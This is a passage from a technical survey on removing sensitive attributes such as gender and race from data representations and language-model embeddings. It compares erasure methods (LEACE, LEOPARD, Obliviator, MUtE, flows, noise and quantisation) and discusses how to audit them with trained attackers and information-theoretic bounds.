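| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The new method kept more information about professions in every case, although its training used no profession labels. On the original BERT representations, a classifier predicted the profession with 80.5% accuracy, so erasure lowered accuracy by about six points. The LLaMA figure for gender is nine points above the baseline, which is too much leakage to call removal. Simai and colleagues reported the best of five training runs for every method they compared.

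None of three other kinds of classifier predicted gender from the BERT representations with more than 56.8% accuracy. A more sensitive test found some remaining dependence between Z and S in two datasets of tweets, where S was race as inferred from dialect. The test compares the HSIC between Z and S with its value after randomly shuffling S. It detected no dependence in samples of 1,000 tweets, but with 5,000 tweets it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples from one dataset and 10 of 20 from the other. The trained encoder therefore comes close to the theorem's conditions without meeting them, and an attacker with enough data could still learn something about S.

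Another experiment shows why an encoder with no inverse is useful. Simai and colleagues edited a language model's hidden states to hide whether a prompt was toxic, then trained new classifiers to detect toxicity. The classifiers were 86.8% accurate on the untouched states and 71.3% accurate after MiMiC, an invertible edit that matches means and covariances. Reversing the MiMiC edit raised accuracy to 84.9%. With their own encoder and decoder, which had no inverse to apply, accuracy was 77.1%. MiMiC therefore hid toxicity better than their method only from an attacker who didn't know the map.

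Even when the autoencoder works perfectly, side information can expose S. Knowing z leaves one possible x for each value of S, so any fact about x that separates these candidates also reveals S. Suppose that people with S = 0 have x = 1 or 2, people with S = 1 have x = 3 or 4, all four values are equally common, and the encoder merges 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Someone who knows only that a person's x is 1 or 4 can't tell whether S is 0 or 1. If they also learn that the person's z stands for {1, 3}, they can conclude that x is 1 and S is 0.

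## Removing information by merging values or adding noise

An encoder that never reads S can lower I(Z;S) by merging values, so that different x produce the same z, or by adding noise, so that the same x can produce different z. Either way, someone who sees z cannot be sure which x it came from. How much this hides about S depends on which values of x become confused with each other.

The table compares six ways of publishing the districts. As before, Y is 1 in districts b and d and 0 in a and c.

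| Encoder | I(Z;S), in bits | Best attacker's accuracy | Information about the district, in bits | Accuracy on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the district | 0.325 | 80% | 2 | 100% |
| Merge a with b, and c with d | 0.278 | 80% | 1 | 50% |
| Merge a with c, and b with d | 0.029 | 60% | 1 | 100% |
| Merge a with d, and b with c | 0 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Half of the time, replace the district with a random one | 0.074 | 65% | 0.45 | 75% |
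| Merge a with c, and b with d, but move a random half of a's residents to {b, d} | 0 | 50% | 0.70 | 87.5% |

All three pure merges halve the information about the district, but they remove very different amounts of information about S. Merging a with b removes little of it, because S = 1 is common in both districts. Merging a with d removes all of it, because the two districts have opposite shares of S = 1.

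If the producer replaces a random share q of the values, the replacements have the same distribution in both groups, so the statistical distance D shrinks by a factor of 1 − q. It reaches zero only when every value is replaced, which leaves nothing useful. Noise also protects less if the producer publishes the same data again with fresh noise, whereas publishing a merged value again reveals nothing new. Two independent noisy copies raise the best attacker's accuracy from 65% to 66%, and with enough copies it returns to 80%.

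In the last row, carefully placed noise makes Z independent of S, because the code {b, d} covers 0.35 + 0.05 + 0.225 = 62.5% of people with S = 1 and 0.15 + 0.45 + 0.025 = 62.5% of people with S = 0. The producer needs to know the share of S = 1 in each district, but not any individual resident's S. With realistic data, the difficulty is finding out what to merge.

### Linear erasure

A projection deletes some directions from a space of representations, so it gives two points the same output if they differ only along deleted directions. LEACE, whose oracle version appeared above, is a projection. It makes the smallest linear edit that gives every group the same mean, and when S has two values it deletes a single direction. Finding this direction requires S, but the projection can then be applied to new people without knowing their S.

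*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* recounts that equal group means are necessary and sufficient to defeat linear attackers. The proof of sufficiency is short. Suppose an attacker computes a score w·z + b and trains it with a convex loss, as in logistic regression. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each person's score with their group's average score cannot increase the loss. If the group means are equal, these average scores are equal too, so a constant score does at least as well as the attacker's.

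Sometimes this removes all information about the group. In the earlier example with 400 weak features, the two groups are normal with the same covariance and differ only in their means, so making the means equal makes the distributions identical. Deleting one dimension of the 400, the direction along which all the features rise together, therefore lowers the best attacker's accuracy from 98% to 50%.

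In other cases LEACE removes no information. With the district codes 2, 3, 5 and 1, both groups already have a mean of 2.75, so LEACE leaves the data unchanged and I(Z;S) stays at 0.325 bits. Even a classifier that predicts S from a single cut-off is still right 70% of the time, because the guarantee covers attackers that minimise a convex loss and this classifier is chosen to minimise the number of errors.

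*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* tested LEACE on two groups of points scattered at random in three dimensions, with no point in common. LEACE kept most of the information about the points but leaked much about which group each point belonged to. This is expected, because a linear layer rarely merges any of a finite number of scattered points.

### LEOPARD

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keep the projection but choose it by comparing the groups' whole distributions. Their method, LEOPARD, works as follows:

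1. Choose the number r of dimensions to keep, and start with a matrix U that has r columns.
2. Project a large batch of representations with UUᵀ and compute the squared MMD between the groups. The kernel is a sum of five Gaussian kernels whose bandwidths range from an eighth of the typical distance between points to twice that distance.
3. Adjust U by gradient descent to lower γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD², where the first term keeps the columns perpendicular and of length 1.
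4. After training, replace UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection, which uses its r leading eigenvectors.

An orthogonal projection cannot rescale the directions it keeps, so it cannot lower the MMD simply by shrinking the output. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that the MMD penalty worked poorly on strong linear signals, so a "cascaded" version applies LEACE first.

The table gives results on Bias in Bios with 768-dimensional BERT representations. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that train a neural network to spread out the representations within each group.

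| Representation | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Always guess the most common answer | 53.5% | 33.5% |

With 150 dimensions, LEOPARD hides gender slightly better than KRaM does and keeps much more information about professions. FaRM does better than LEOPARD on another measure, the length of the message needed to transmit everyone's gender with the help of an attacker's predictions. The message was 237 kilobits long for FaRM and about 193 for LEOPARD.

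On a dataset of tweets, where S was race as inferred from dialect, LEOPARD did worse than both older methods. With only 15 of 300 dimensions left, an attacker could still predict race with 57.2% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for FaRM and KRaM. Accuracy on sentiment was also lower, at 70.2% compared with 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger explain that when a representation encodes an attribute nonlinearly, a projection has to delete a large part of the space to hide it.

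Their fairness results also imply more leakage than their gender attacker detected. They trained a classifier to predict professions from the 50-dimensional representation and compared how often it predicted each profession for women and for men. The absolute differences summed to 0.29 over all 28 professions. Half of this sum, 0.145, is the statistical distance between the two groups' predictions. The predictions depend only on Z, so D is at least 0.145 for Z itself, and the best attacker's balanced accuracy is at least 57%. The attacker they trained to predict gender had a plain accuracy of only 54.1%.

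### The objection to invertible functions

Saillenfest and Lemberger use a map that is non-invertible from the start. They object that the methods behind FaRM and KRaM try to erase information by learning invertible functions, "which only become nearly non-invertible after optimization".

The objection identifies a real weakness, since a network that need not merge any inputs may only have hidden the attribute. But being non-invertible on the whole space does not guarantee removal either. A projection to 50 dimensions is still likely to be one-to-one on the dataset's 399,423 biographies, for the reasons given earlier for linear layers. The projection does guarantee that nobody can recover a deleted coordinate that varies independently of the others, but whether it also removes S depends on what the remaining coordinates contain.

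Later tests support the suspicion that the older methods leave information behind. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) used several nonlinear classifiers to try to recover the sensitive attribute from the outputs of earlier methods, including FaRM and KRaM, and reported the most successful classifier's result. On BERT representations of biographies and tweets, that classifier scored 8 to 12 percentage points above chance even against the best earlier method. When BERT had first been fine-tuned on the task, the margin was 12 to 14 points.

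### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a shortcut in earlier kernel methods, which map the representation into a kernel's feature space and apply linear erasure there. This stops attackers that are linear in that space, but not those that use nonlinear patterns in it.

Obliviator instead trains a network whose output Z has a low HSIC with S. It works in rounds, and in each round the network minimises

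HSIC(Z,S) − τ₁ HSIC(Z,X) − τ₂ HSIC(Z,Xᵢ) − τ₃ HSIC(Z,Y)

Here X is the original representation, Xᵢ is the input to the current round, and the constants τ set the weight of each goal. A producer without labels for Y leaves out the last term. Between rounds, a second step searches for functions of Z that covary as strongly as possible with X, Xᵢ and Y but have no covariance with S in the kernel's feature space. Their values become the next round's input. This is meant to make useful information easier for the next network to find, so that it is less likely to be lost along with S. The rounds continue until the attackers score close to chance.

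Obliviator reached that point on all three tasks that Akbari and colleagues tested, and it kept more accuracy on Y than the other methods at every level of leakage. How much accuracy it lost depended heavily on whether it was given the labels for Y. On tweets, it kept nearly all its task accuracy with those labels and lost noticeably more without them.

Because the method uses HSIC, it has two weaknesses described earlier. An HSIC value near zero between Z and S does not bound the information about S that remains in Z, and a high value between Z and X is poor evidence that Z has kept the information in X.

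### MUtE

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) uses a separate invertible map for each group, as Fair Normalizing Flows does, but chooses the map by each person's predicted S instead of recorded S. The encoder therefore needs only x. It is one-to-one within each predicted group but merges people from different predicted groups.

Each map repeatedly rotates the space and then replaces every coordinate with the standard normal value at that coordinate's percentile within the group. With enough rounds, each group approaches the same standard normal distribution. Fitting the maps requires no gradient descent.

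The weak point is the prediction of S. In the earlier example, X is uniform between 0 and 1 when S = 0 and between 0 and 2 when S = 1. The correct maps leave x unchanged for the first group and halve it for the second. The best predictor guesses S = 0 for every x below 1, so half of the people with S = 1 go through the wrong map. After the mapping, a quarter of the S = 1 group is below 0.5 and three quarters are above, while the S = 0 group is still evenly spread. D falls from 0.5 to 0.25, whereas using recorded values of S would have reduced it to zero. Saillenfest acknowledges that such errors rule out exact erasure.

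On Bias in Bios, attackers using MUtE's representations did no better than always guessing the most common answer. A classifier using the same representations predicted professions with 70.2% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for FaRM and 51.2% for KRaM. On tweets, MUtE's sentiment accuracy was about two percentage points lower than that of FaRM and KRaM.

The Bias in Bios result does not amount to removal, for the same reason as with LEOPARD. The differences between men and women in predicted professions add up to 0.391, so D is at least 0.195 and some attacker has a balanced accuracy of at least 59.8%. Prediction errors can explain very little of this, because gender is predictable from the original representations 99.4% of the time, and sending the other 0.6% of people through the wrong map could raise D by only about 0.01. Most of the gap must come from maps that do not fully align the two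 groups.

Saillenfest also examined which people the method merges, by finding a person's counterpart in the other group, as with Fair Normalizing Flows, and converting the result to text. In short biographies, 85% of the gendered words in the output matched the new gender, compared with 65% for the better of two linear methods. Other details changed too, such as one man's doctorate from the University of South Carolina, which became a woman's from a university in Pennsylvania. Some of these changes are errors in the conversion to text, but they suggest that the merged pairs differ in more than gender.

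### Deleting one coordinate of a flow

A flow loses nothing by itself, but the producer can train it to gather the information about S in one coordinate and then delete that coordinate. Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors*, modified FairNF in this way. The new encoder is

x̂ = f_p⁻¹(π(f_all(x)))

where π sets the first coordinate to zero. An added loss term trains the first flow so that this coordinate predicts S as well as possible.

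Training one coordinate to contain S does not force S out of the others. Let Z₁ be the deleted coordinate and Z_rest the remaining ones. By the chain rule,

I(X;S) = I(Z_rest;S) + I(Z₁;S|Z_rest)

Deleting Z₁ removes only the last term, which is the information Z₁ adds to the other coordinates. That term is zero if the other coordinates already contain the same information.

In the district example, the amount of information about S that remains after deleting Z₁ depends on the other coordinates. Let Z₁ record whether a person lives in {a, b} or {c, d}, which predicts S with 80% accuracy. Deleting Z₁ leaves no information about S if the second coordinate separates {a, d} from {b, c}, but leaves 0.029 bits if it separates {a, c} from {b, d}. The loss term is the same in both cases because it depends only on Z₁.

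A well-trained flow does offer some protection, because it makes the coordinates independent of each other across the whole population, as they are in a standard normal distribution. In that case

I(Z_rest;S) ≤ I(X;S) − I(Z₁;S)

The mutual information I(X;S) equals I(Z₁;S) + I(Z_rest;S|Z₁). When Z₁ and Z_rest are independent, the last term equals I(Z_rest;S,Z₁), which is at least I(Z_rest;S). Independent coordinates therefore cannot contain the same information about S, and if Z₁ contains all the information X has about S, Z_rest contains none. But FairNF also trains its flows to predict Y, which can make the coordinates dependent.

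Cerrato and colleagues tested the idea on two normally distributed groups with two features, centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Deleting a coordinate without training it to predict S did not make the groups mix better. This makes sense because the best attacker identifies the group correctly 76% of the time from both features, and still 69% of the time if the producer deletes only the first. Deleting the direction that joins the two centres would reduce this to 50%. With the added loss term, the groups mixed almost as well as two samples from the same distribution, but the output collapsed towards a line.

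The evidence from real data is weaker. Cerrato and colleagues trained attackers on the outputs of their new models and several older ones, and report that the improvements were very small when measured by AUC.

*Constructing Fair Latent Space for Intersection of Fairness and Explainability* (Joo, Han and colleagues, 2024) feeds the output of an existing image model into a flow and divides the flow's output into a part for the label Y and a part for S. One loss pulls together images that have the same label but a different S, and others make the coordinates uncorrelated and normally distributed. The complete output still contains all the information in the flow's input, so the researchers can change one attribute and generate the altered face. Information about S can decrease only for someone who receives the label part alone.

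On photographs of celebrities, with sex as S and "attractive" as Y, the demographic parity gap fell from 51.2 to 25.5 percentage points and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 75.2%. For "bushy brows", the gap fell from 15.2 to 6.7 points, but accuracy dropped from 89.4% to 78.2%. The main experiments don't test how well an attacker can predict sex from the label part, but the remaining gap of 25.5 points for "attractive" means that D is at least 0.255 and the best attacker's balanced accuracy is at least 62.7%.

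When Joo and colleagues added the losses one at a time, the loss that makes the output normally distributed reduced the gap the most, from 35.6 to 25.5 points. The inequality above may explain why, since this loss pushes the two parts towards independence.

### Rounding and random binary codes

Rounding merges neighbouring values, so it removes information about S only where the merged values differ in how often S = 1. If S is 1 when X is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, rounding X down to one decimal place leaves S fully determined. Even a one-bit output can record a two-valued attribute.

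Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks*, combine rounding with noise. In one layer of their network, neuron i computes a number θᵢ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 with probability θᵢ and 0 otherwise. Since S is discrete, the information in one neuron is easy to compute:

I(Zᵢ;S) = h(mean of θᵢ) − Σ P(s) h(mean of θᵢ in group s)

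This quantity changes smoothly with the weights, unlike the mutual information of a deterministic network, so gradient descent can use it. Training minimises its sum over all neurons together with a loss for Y.

Cerrato and colleagues state a lemma that a layer's information about S is at most the sum of its individual neurons' information about S. The lemma is false. If one neuron separates {a, c} from {b, d} and another separates {a, d} from {b, c}, the first has 0.029 bits about S and the second has none, but together they identify the district and reveal all 0.325 bits. The proof assumes that informativeness, defined as the sum minus the layer's information, is never negative, but in this example it is −0.296 bits.

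The bound holds if the neurons are independent within each group. In this network they are independent given x, which is not enough because x varies within a group. Reducing the sum to zero therefore guarantees only that no single neuron contains information about S.

The same paper describes an alternative that estimates the layer's distribution in each group by counting how often each code occurs. This captures combinations of neurons but needs far more data as the layer grows. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible codes, but thirty have about a billion, most of which would never appear in a dataset of ordinary size.

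### Continuous noise

A variational encoder computes a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each person and publishes a random draw from that normal distribution. Noise only helps if it is large compared with the differences between people, and a network could escape it by making μ(x) enormous. The usual remedy is to penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each person's distribution and a fixed one r(z), normally the standard normal. Averaged over people, this penalty is also an upper bound on the information about S:

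I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) ≤ E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))]

The first step is the data processing inequality. The second holds because the average divergence equals I(Z;X) plus the divergence of p(z) from r(z), which is never negative.

This bound holds against every attacker but can be too loose to be useful, because it includes everything Z reveals about X. For example, the earlier feature is normal with standard deviation 1 and has a mean of 1 in one group and −1 in the other. It contains 0.49 bits about S, and the best attacker can guess S correctly 84% of the time. If the encoder halves x and adds normal noise with variance 0.5, the actual information about S falls to about 0.21 bits and the best attacker's accuracy to 72%. But the bound is 0.5 bits, which is more than the 0.49 bits in the original feature.

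A tighter bound subtracts what Z reveals about X within each group:

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S)

In the example, the last term is 0.29 bits, which reduces the bound to 0.21 bits. A decoder that receives both z and s can provide a lower bound on this term, based on how well it reconstructs x. Training then encourages the encoder to keep information that does not depend on S, much as the decoder in Simai and colleagues' autoencoder does. Converting the training loss into bits also requires the entropy of X within each group. Training can ignore this entropy because the encoder does not affect it, but it is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions.

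### The cost when S and Y are related

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if Y is more common in one group than in the other. Let Δ be the difference between the groups' rates of Y = 1, and let e₀ and e₁ be a classifier's error rates in the two groups. A group's rate of positive predictions differs from its true rate by at most its error rate, and the two groups' rates of positive predictions differ by at most D. The triangle inequality then gives

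e₀ + e₁ ≥ Δ − D

When D = 0, this is the limit Zhao and Gordon proved. The general version shows that a producer can recover accuracy by leaving some information about S in the representation.

In the district example, Δ is 0.2. Merging a with c and b with d leaves D at 0.2, which allows perfect accuracy. With D = 0, accuracy can be at most 90%, as before. The encoder that randomises district a achieves 87.5%, the highest accuracy possible at D = 0 for an encoder that sees only the district. Reaching 90% would require changing the codes of people from one group only, but each district contains people from both.

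Akbari and colleagues sampled tweets so that 80% of the happy ones and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. Erasure reduced sentiment accuracy more on this sample than on balanced data, which they attribute to a biased estimate of HSIC. But if the two dialects are equally common in the sample, Δ is 0.6, and the limit above means that no classifier using a fully erased representation can be more than 70% accurate on it, even with a perfect estimate of HSIC.

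They also found that accuracy at predicting professions fell less when gender was erased from DeepSeek's representations than from BERT's. They suggest that this trade-off reflects what a model has learned instead of a real-world link between gender and profession. The difference between the two models supports the claim that the trade-off depends on what a model has learned. But if professions differ in their share of women, erasing gender will still reduce accuracy somewhat for every model.

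A separate limit concerns information about X in general, for producers who don't know what Y will be. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* considers the smallest possible leakage ε(u) when Z must keep at least u bits about X:

max(0, u − H(X|S)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(X;S) / H(X)

The lower bound follows from the earlier identity I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S), because I(Z;X|S) is at most H(X|S). A simple encoder attains the upper bound by publishing x for a random share of people and a blank for everyone else, which reduces I(Z;X) and I(Z;S) in the same proportion.

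Blanking records is therefore a useful baseline. For the districts, blanking half of the records keeps 1 bit about X and leaks 0.162 bits about S. Merging a with b and c with d also keeps 1 bit but leaks 0.278 bits, so it is worse than blanking. Random replacement is also slightly worse than blanking, while the other two merges are much better.

If X has more values than S, there is always a random map from X to Z that makes Z independent of S and keeps some information about X. But if S and X each have two values and are related, Z can be independent of S only if it is also independent of X.

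When x determines S but the groups have differently shaped distributions, the random maps mentioned earlier from *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* add just enough noise to make the outputs match. Suppose one group has two values with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the other has two values with probability 0.5 each. The encoder assigns codes 1 and 2 to the second group's values. In the first group, it always assigns code 2 to the less common value, and it assigns the more common value code 1 with probability 5/6 and code 2 otherwise. Both groups then receive each code half of the time. If the groups are the same size, Z keeps 0.80 bits about X, compared with an upper bound H(X|S) of 0.99 bits.

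Finding the least noisy match is computationally hard in general, but a fast approximation comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum entropy when it pairs two distributions. A larger obstacle is that the method needs the probability of every value in each group. For word and text embeddings, the researchers had to estimate these probabilities from samples, so independence is guaranteed only to the extent that the estimates are accurate.

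## Testing the result and proving a limit on every attacker

A producer can test an encoder by training attackers on its output. If an attacker reaches a balanced accuracy of b, the statistical distance D is at least 2b − 1, so an accuracy of 60% on this measure shows that D is at least 0.2. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a better attacker may exist. Only a proof can put an upper limit on D, and a proof based on a sample needs assumptions about the encoder or the data.

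### An audit with trained attackers

No collection of attackers can prove that S is gone, but a careful audit will expose many encoders that have only hidden it. A producer can proceed in this order:

1. Finish training the encoder, then take labelled people whose data played no part in that training. Divide them into a training set, a selection set and a test set for the attackers.
2. Encode these people exactly as users will receive the data, with the same rounding and noise.
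3. Rescale each coordinate of Z to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as measured on the training set.
4. Train new attackers of several families, such as logistic regression, nearest neighbours, random forests and neural networks larger than the adversary used in training.
5. Train the same kinds of attacker on X.
6. Pick the attacker that does best on the selection set and score it once on the test set. Report its balanced accuracy or AUC with a confidence interval, next to the score of an attacker that ignores Z.
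7. If a larger model or more training data still raises the score, continue.

The attackers have to be new because the adversary used in training may never have fully adapted to the encoder. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues point out in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) that most methods update the adversary by only one or a few gradient steps at a time.

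If the attackers also fail on X, their failure on Z is little evidence that the attribute was removed. The score of an attacker that ignores Z is a useful baseline because groups often differ in size. On the Adult dataset of US census records, always guessing the more common sex is right about 68% of the time, so a plain accuracy of 70% is barely better than ignoring Z.

Suppose the test set has 1,000 people from each group and an attacker's balanced accuracy is 52%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 49.8% to 54.2%, so the attacker may be doing no better than chance. The upper end limits only this attacker's accuracy. Choosing the attacker on a separate selection set also matters, because if a producer scored 20 useless attackers on this test set, the best would reach about 52% by luck.

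### Changing the attacker

Xu and colleagues trained encoders against one family of attackers and then attacked them with others. They used three families: a kernel method that predicts a person's S from the S of similar people, a two-layer neural network and a three-layer one. On three datasets, each family usually recovered the least about S from encoders trained against that same family.

In one case, an encoder trained against the kernel method made the groups look well mixed in a plot, but the two-layer network still predicted S with an AUC of 0.857. A kernel method can learn almost any pattern with enough data, so training against a flexible adversary does not guarantee protection against a simpler attacker of another kind.

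Balunović and colleagues compared four methods on the Adult dataset, where S is sex and Y is whether a person earns more than $50,000. The methods included Madras and colleagues' adversarial method LAFTR, Roy and Boddeti's MaxEnt-ARL, and Jaiswal and colleagues' Adversarial Forgetting.

| Method | Accuracy on Y | Attacker from the training family | Different attack | Calculated limit for any attacker |
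|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 85.99% | 66.68% | 74.50% | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.90% | 50.00% | 85.18% | none |
| LAFTR | 86.09% | 72.05% | 84.58% | none |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.43% | not applicable | 59.56% | 61.12% |

LAFTR's training adversary had one hidden layer of 8 neurons, while the attacker that reached 84.58% had three layers of 200 neurons each. For MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting, a simple preprocessing step was enough for the attack to succeed. MaxEnt-ARL's score of exactly 50.00% against its own adversary suggests that these are balanced accuracies, since a constant guess would otherwise score about 68% or 32%. If so, that adversary did no better than chance, yet D is at least 0.70 for MaxEnt-ARL.

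For Fair Normalizing Flows, the trained attacker came within 1.6 percentage points of the calculated limit without exceeding it. This is good evidence that the limit is close to the true maximum on this dataset, although the limit still depends on the density estimates.

Sampling error is a smaller problem for this method because the best attacker is known. According to the formula that Balunović and colleagues prove, about 3,500 samples from each group are enough for 95% confidence that D exceeds its estimate by no more than 0.05. A margin of 0.01 requires about 87,000 from each group. The producer can easily draw these samples from the estimated densities, but drawing more does not correct errors in those densities.

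### The preprocessing step that exposed S

MaxEnt-ARL failed under standard scaling, which subtracts the mean from each coordinate of Z and divides the result by the standard deviation. Gupta and colleagues discovered this on the Adult dataset. An attacker with the same design as the training adversary could not predict sex at all from the raw output but predicted it easily after scaling.

Standard scaling is invertible as long as no coordinate is constant, so it cannot have added any information about S. The encoder had only obfuscated that information.

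A likely explanation is that the groups differed by amounts too small for the adversary to learn from in the time it had, much as the district codes 0.01 to 0.04 produced an MMD close to zero. However, Gupta and colleagues also trained MaxEnt-ARL against an adversary with batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. Scaling still exposed S, so the small scale may be only part of the explanation.

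Many users scale their data before training a classifier, so this can happen without an attack. After scaling, some adversarially trained representations led to larger demographic parity gaps than the original data did with no fairness method.

### Eight methods on six datasets

Cerrato and colleagues searched for good attackers on a much larger scale with automated machine learning software, which prepares the data, tries several types of model and tunes each one. The six datasets included COMPAS, Adult and census data from Alaska and Hawaii. The researchers chose those two states because the automated attackers predicted S from X much better there than linear models did, which suggested that S would be hard to remove.

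For each method and dataset, they split the data at random 15 times. On each split, with the fairness penalty switched off, they tried 100 settings using three-fold cross-validation and kept the one that predicted Y best. They then retrained the encoder with 11 different weights on the penalty, from 0 to 1. This took about 225,000 model fits and produced 7,920 final encoders. The 110,000 automated attacker fits amount to about 14 per encoder.

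| Method | Type of encoder | Attackers at high penalty weights |
|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Random binary outputs | Near chance |
| DetBinaryMI | Rounded outputs without noise | Near chance |
| VFAE and ICVAE | Continuous noise | Near chance |
| DebiasClassifier | Deterministic, trained against an adversary | Often well above chance |
| Deep Domain Confusion | Deterministic, trained with an MMD penalty | Often well above chance |
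| LFR | Deterministic in the software they used | Often well above chance |
| NVP | Two flows with one coordinate deleted between them | Often well above chance |

DetBinaryMI is BinaryMI without the random sampling, so its result suggests that rounding alone can be enough when training also penalises information about S.

The results agree with the theorem that networks built from one-to-one layers keep all the information about S, but the theorem cannot fully explain them. Cerrato and colleagues also tested a version of DebiasClassifier with ReLU activations, which the theorem does not cover. The attackers' scores hardly changed as the penalty increased, and this version did not consistently remove S either. The theorem also does not cover NVP, because deleting a coordinate makes the encoder many-to-one.

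A network that can merge inputs still has to learn which ones to merge. Once the adversary can no longer predict the sensitive attribute from the encoder's output, it provides little training signal for removing whatever information about the attribute remains. This would explain DebiasClassifier's failures with either activation function.

Some of the noisy encoders' advantage over the deterministic ones may come from discarding more information of every kind. The same penalty weight can have different effects in different methods, and the deterministic encoders generally predicted Y more accurately. The noisy encoders' near-chance scores are also only lower bounds on what an attacker could recover.

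Some encoders led to fair decisions while S remained recoverable. On COMPAS, DebiasClassifier's own predictions came close to demographic parity, but the automated attackers could still predict S from its representation. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that when S and Y are correlated, a classifier that predicts Y poorly will also treat the groups roughly equally. Its decisions then look fair because it uses the representation poorly, and another user could extract more from the same representation. They therefore recommend testing the decisions and the representation separately.

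### From mutual information to a limit on decisions

A producer who knew I(Z;S) could limit every attacker without training any. Gupta and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, similar in purpose to the one by McNamara and colleagues. Let π be the share of people with S = 1, and let Δ be the demographic parity gap of any decision rule that uses only Z. With mutual information in natural units (1 bit is 0.693), the bound is

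I(Z;S) ≥ (1 − π) f(πΔ) + π f((1 − π)Δ)

where f(V) is the larger of

ln[(2 + V)/(2 − V)] − 2V/(2 + V) and V²/2 + V⁴/36 + V⁶/288

The right-hand side increases with Δ, so a limit on I(Z;S) also limits Δ. The proof first shows that the gap is at most the distance between the two groups' distributions. It then compares each group's distribution with the whole population's, using a known inequality between distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence.

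With equal groups, the bound reduces to I(Z;S) ≥ f(Δ/2). In the district example, I(Z;S) is 0.325 bits, or 0.225 nats, so the bound only guarantees that Δ is at most 1.33, which is uninformative because a parity gap cannot exceed 1. For equal groups, the published bound gives no useful limit whenever I(Z;S) is above about 0.18 bits.

It is weaker than necessary because the proof uses the integral of |p(z|S=1) − p(z|S=0)| as its distance, which is twice D. Since Δ is at most D, the same argument works with 2Δ in place of Δ. The limit for the districts then falls to 0.66, close to the 0.64 from McNamara and colleagues' bound and the true value of 0.60.

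Even a tight bound requires knowing I(Z;S) very precisely. When I(Z;S) is small and the groups are equal in size, D can be as large as about 1.18 times the square root of I(Z;S) in bits. If the true value is 0.01 bits but the estimate is zero, the producer could miss a parity gap of 12 percentage points.

### Why estimates of mutual information are weak evidence

The most common way to estimate I(Z;S) is to train an attacker and measure how far its prediction loss falls below H(S). This captures only the information that the attacker can use, so it is another lower bound on I(Z;S) and depends on the choice of attacker.

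Xu and colleagues describe problems with two other estimators. The contrastive estimator CPC scores how well a model can pick out a person's own Z from a batch of N candidates, and its estimate can never exceed log₂ N bits. The NWJ estimator has no such ceiling, but at its optimum its variance is at least (e^I − 1)/N, where I is the true mutual information in natural units.

Neither problem is serious when a producer estimates I(Z;S) directly for a two-valued attribute, because I(Z;S) is then at most 1 bit. They matter when a method uses the earlier identity I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S), because each term on the right can be many bits. Gupta and colleagues use this identity in training, with an upper bound on I(Z;X) and a contrastive lower bound on I(Z;X|S). The difference is a valid upper bound on I(Z;S), but it can be too loose to be useful. Suppose Z keeps 12 bits about X within each group,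 and the contrastive estimate uses 256 candidates. The estimate is then at most 8 bits, so the upper bound on I(Z;S) is at least 4 bits too high. With NWJ and 1,000 samples, the estimate of a 12-bit term would have a standard deviation of at least 2.9 bits.

Gupta and colleagues also doubled the weight on I(Z;X|S) in most experiments because this gave better results. With this change, the quantity they minimised is no longer an upper bound on I(Z;S). Their representations remained comparatively fair when they changed the downstream classifier, which supports the method but does not prove a limit on every attacker.

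Estimating mutual information by counting how often each code occurs has the opposite bias. Suppose Z has 1,024 equally common codes and is independent of S. A sample of 10,000 people will contain about ten people per code, and by chance few codes will have exactly equal numbers from each group. The estimate will therefore average about 0.08 bits, although the true value is zero. If Z is continuous, nearly every person has a unique code, so counting makes Z appear to determine S completely.

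### What a finite sample can certify

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, study when a sample can reveal the true value of D. The answer depends on a different measure of the information between X and Z, the chi-squared mutual information:

I_χ²(X;Z) = E[(p(z|x)/p(z) − 1)²]

Here x and z are independent draws from their overall distributions. For a deterministic encoder with k possible codes, this measure equals k − 1, however common each code is, so it is 3 for the four districts. It is infinite for a one-to-one encoder of continuous data.

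They prove that for any way of training an attacker on n labelled people, some distribution of the data makes its average shortfall from D at least

(1 − 1/I_χ²(X;Z))ⁿ

For example, suppose there are k equally common codes, and a coin flip decides whether everyone with a given code has S = 1 or S = 0. The code determines S, so D is 1. But an attacker knows S only for the codes in its sample of n labelled people, and the chance that a new person's code is missing from the sample is (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. With 10,000 labelled people, this chance is less than 0.01% if there are 1,000 codes and 99% if there are a million.

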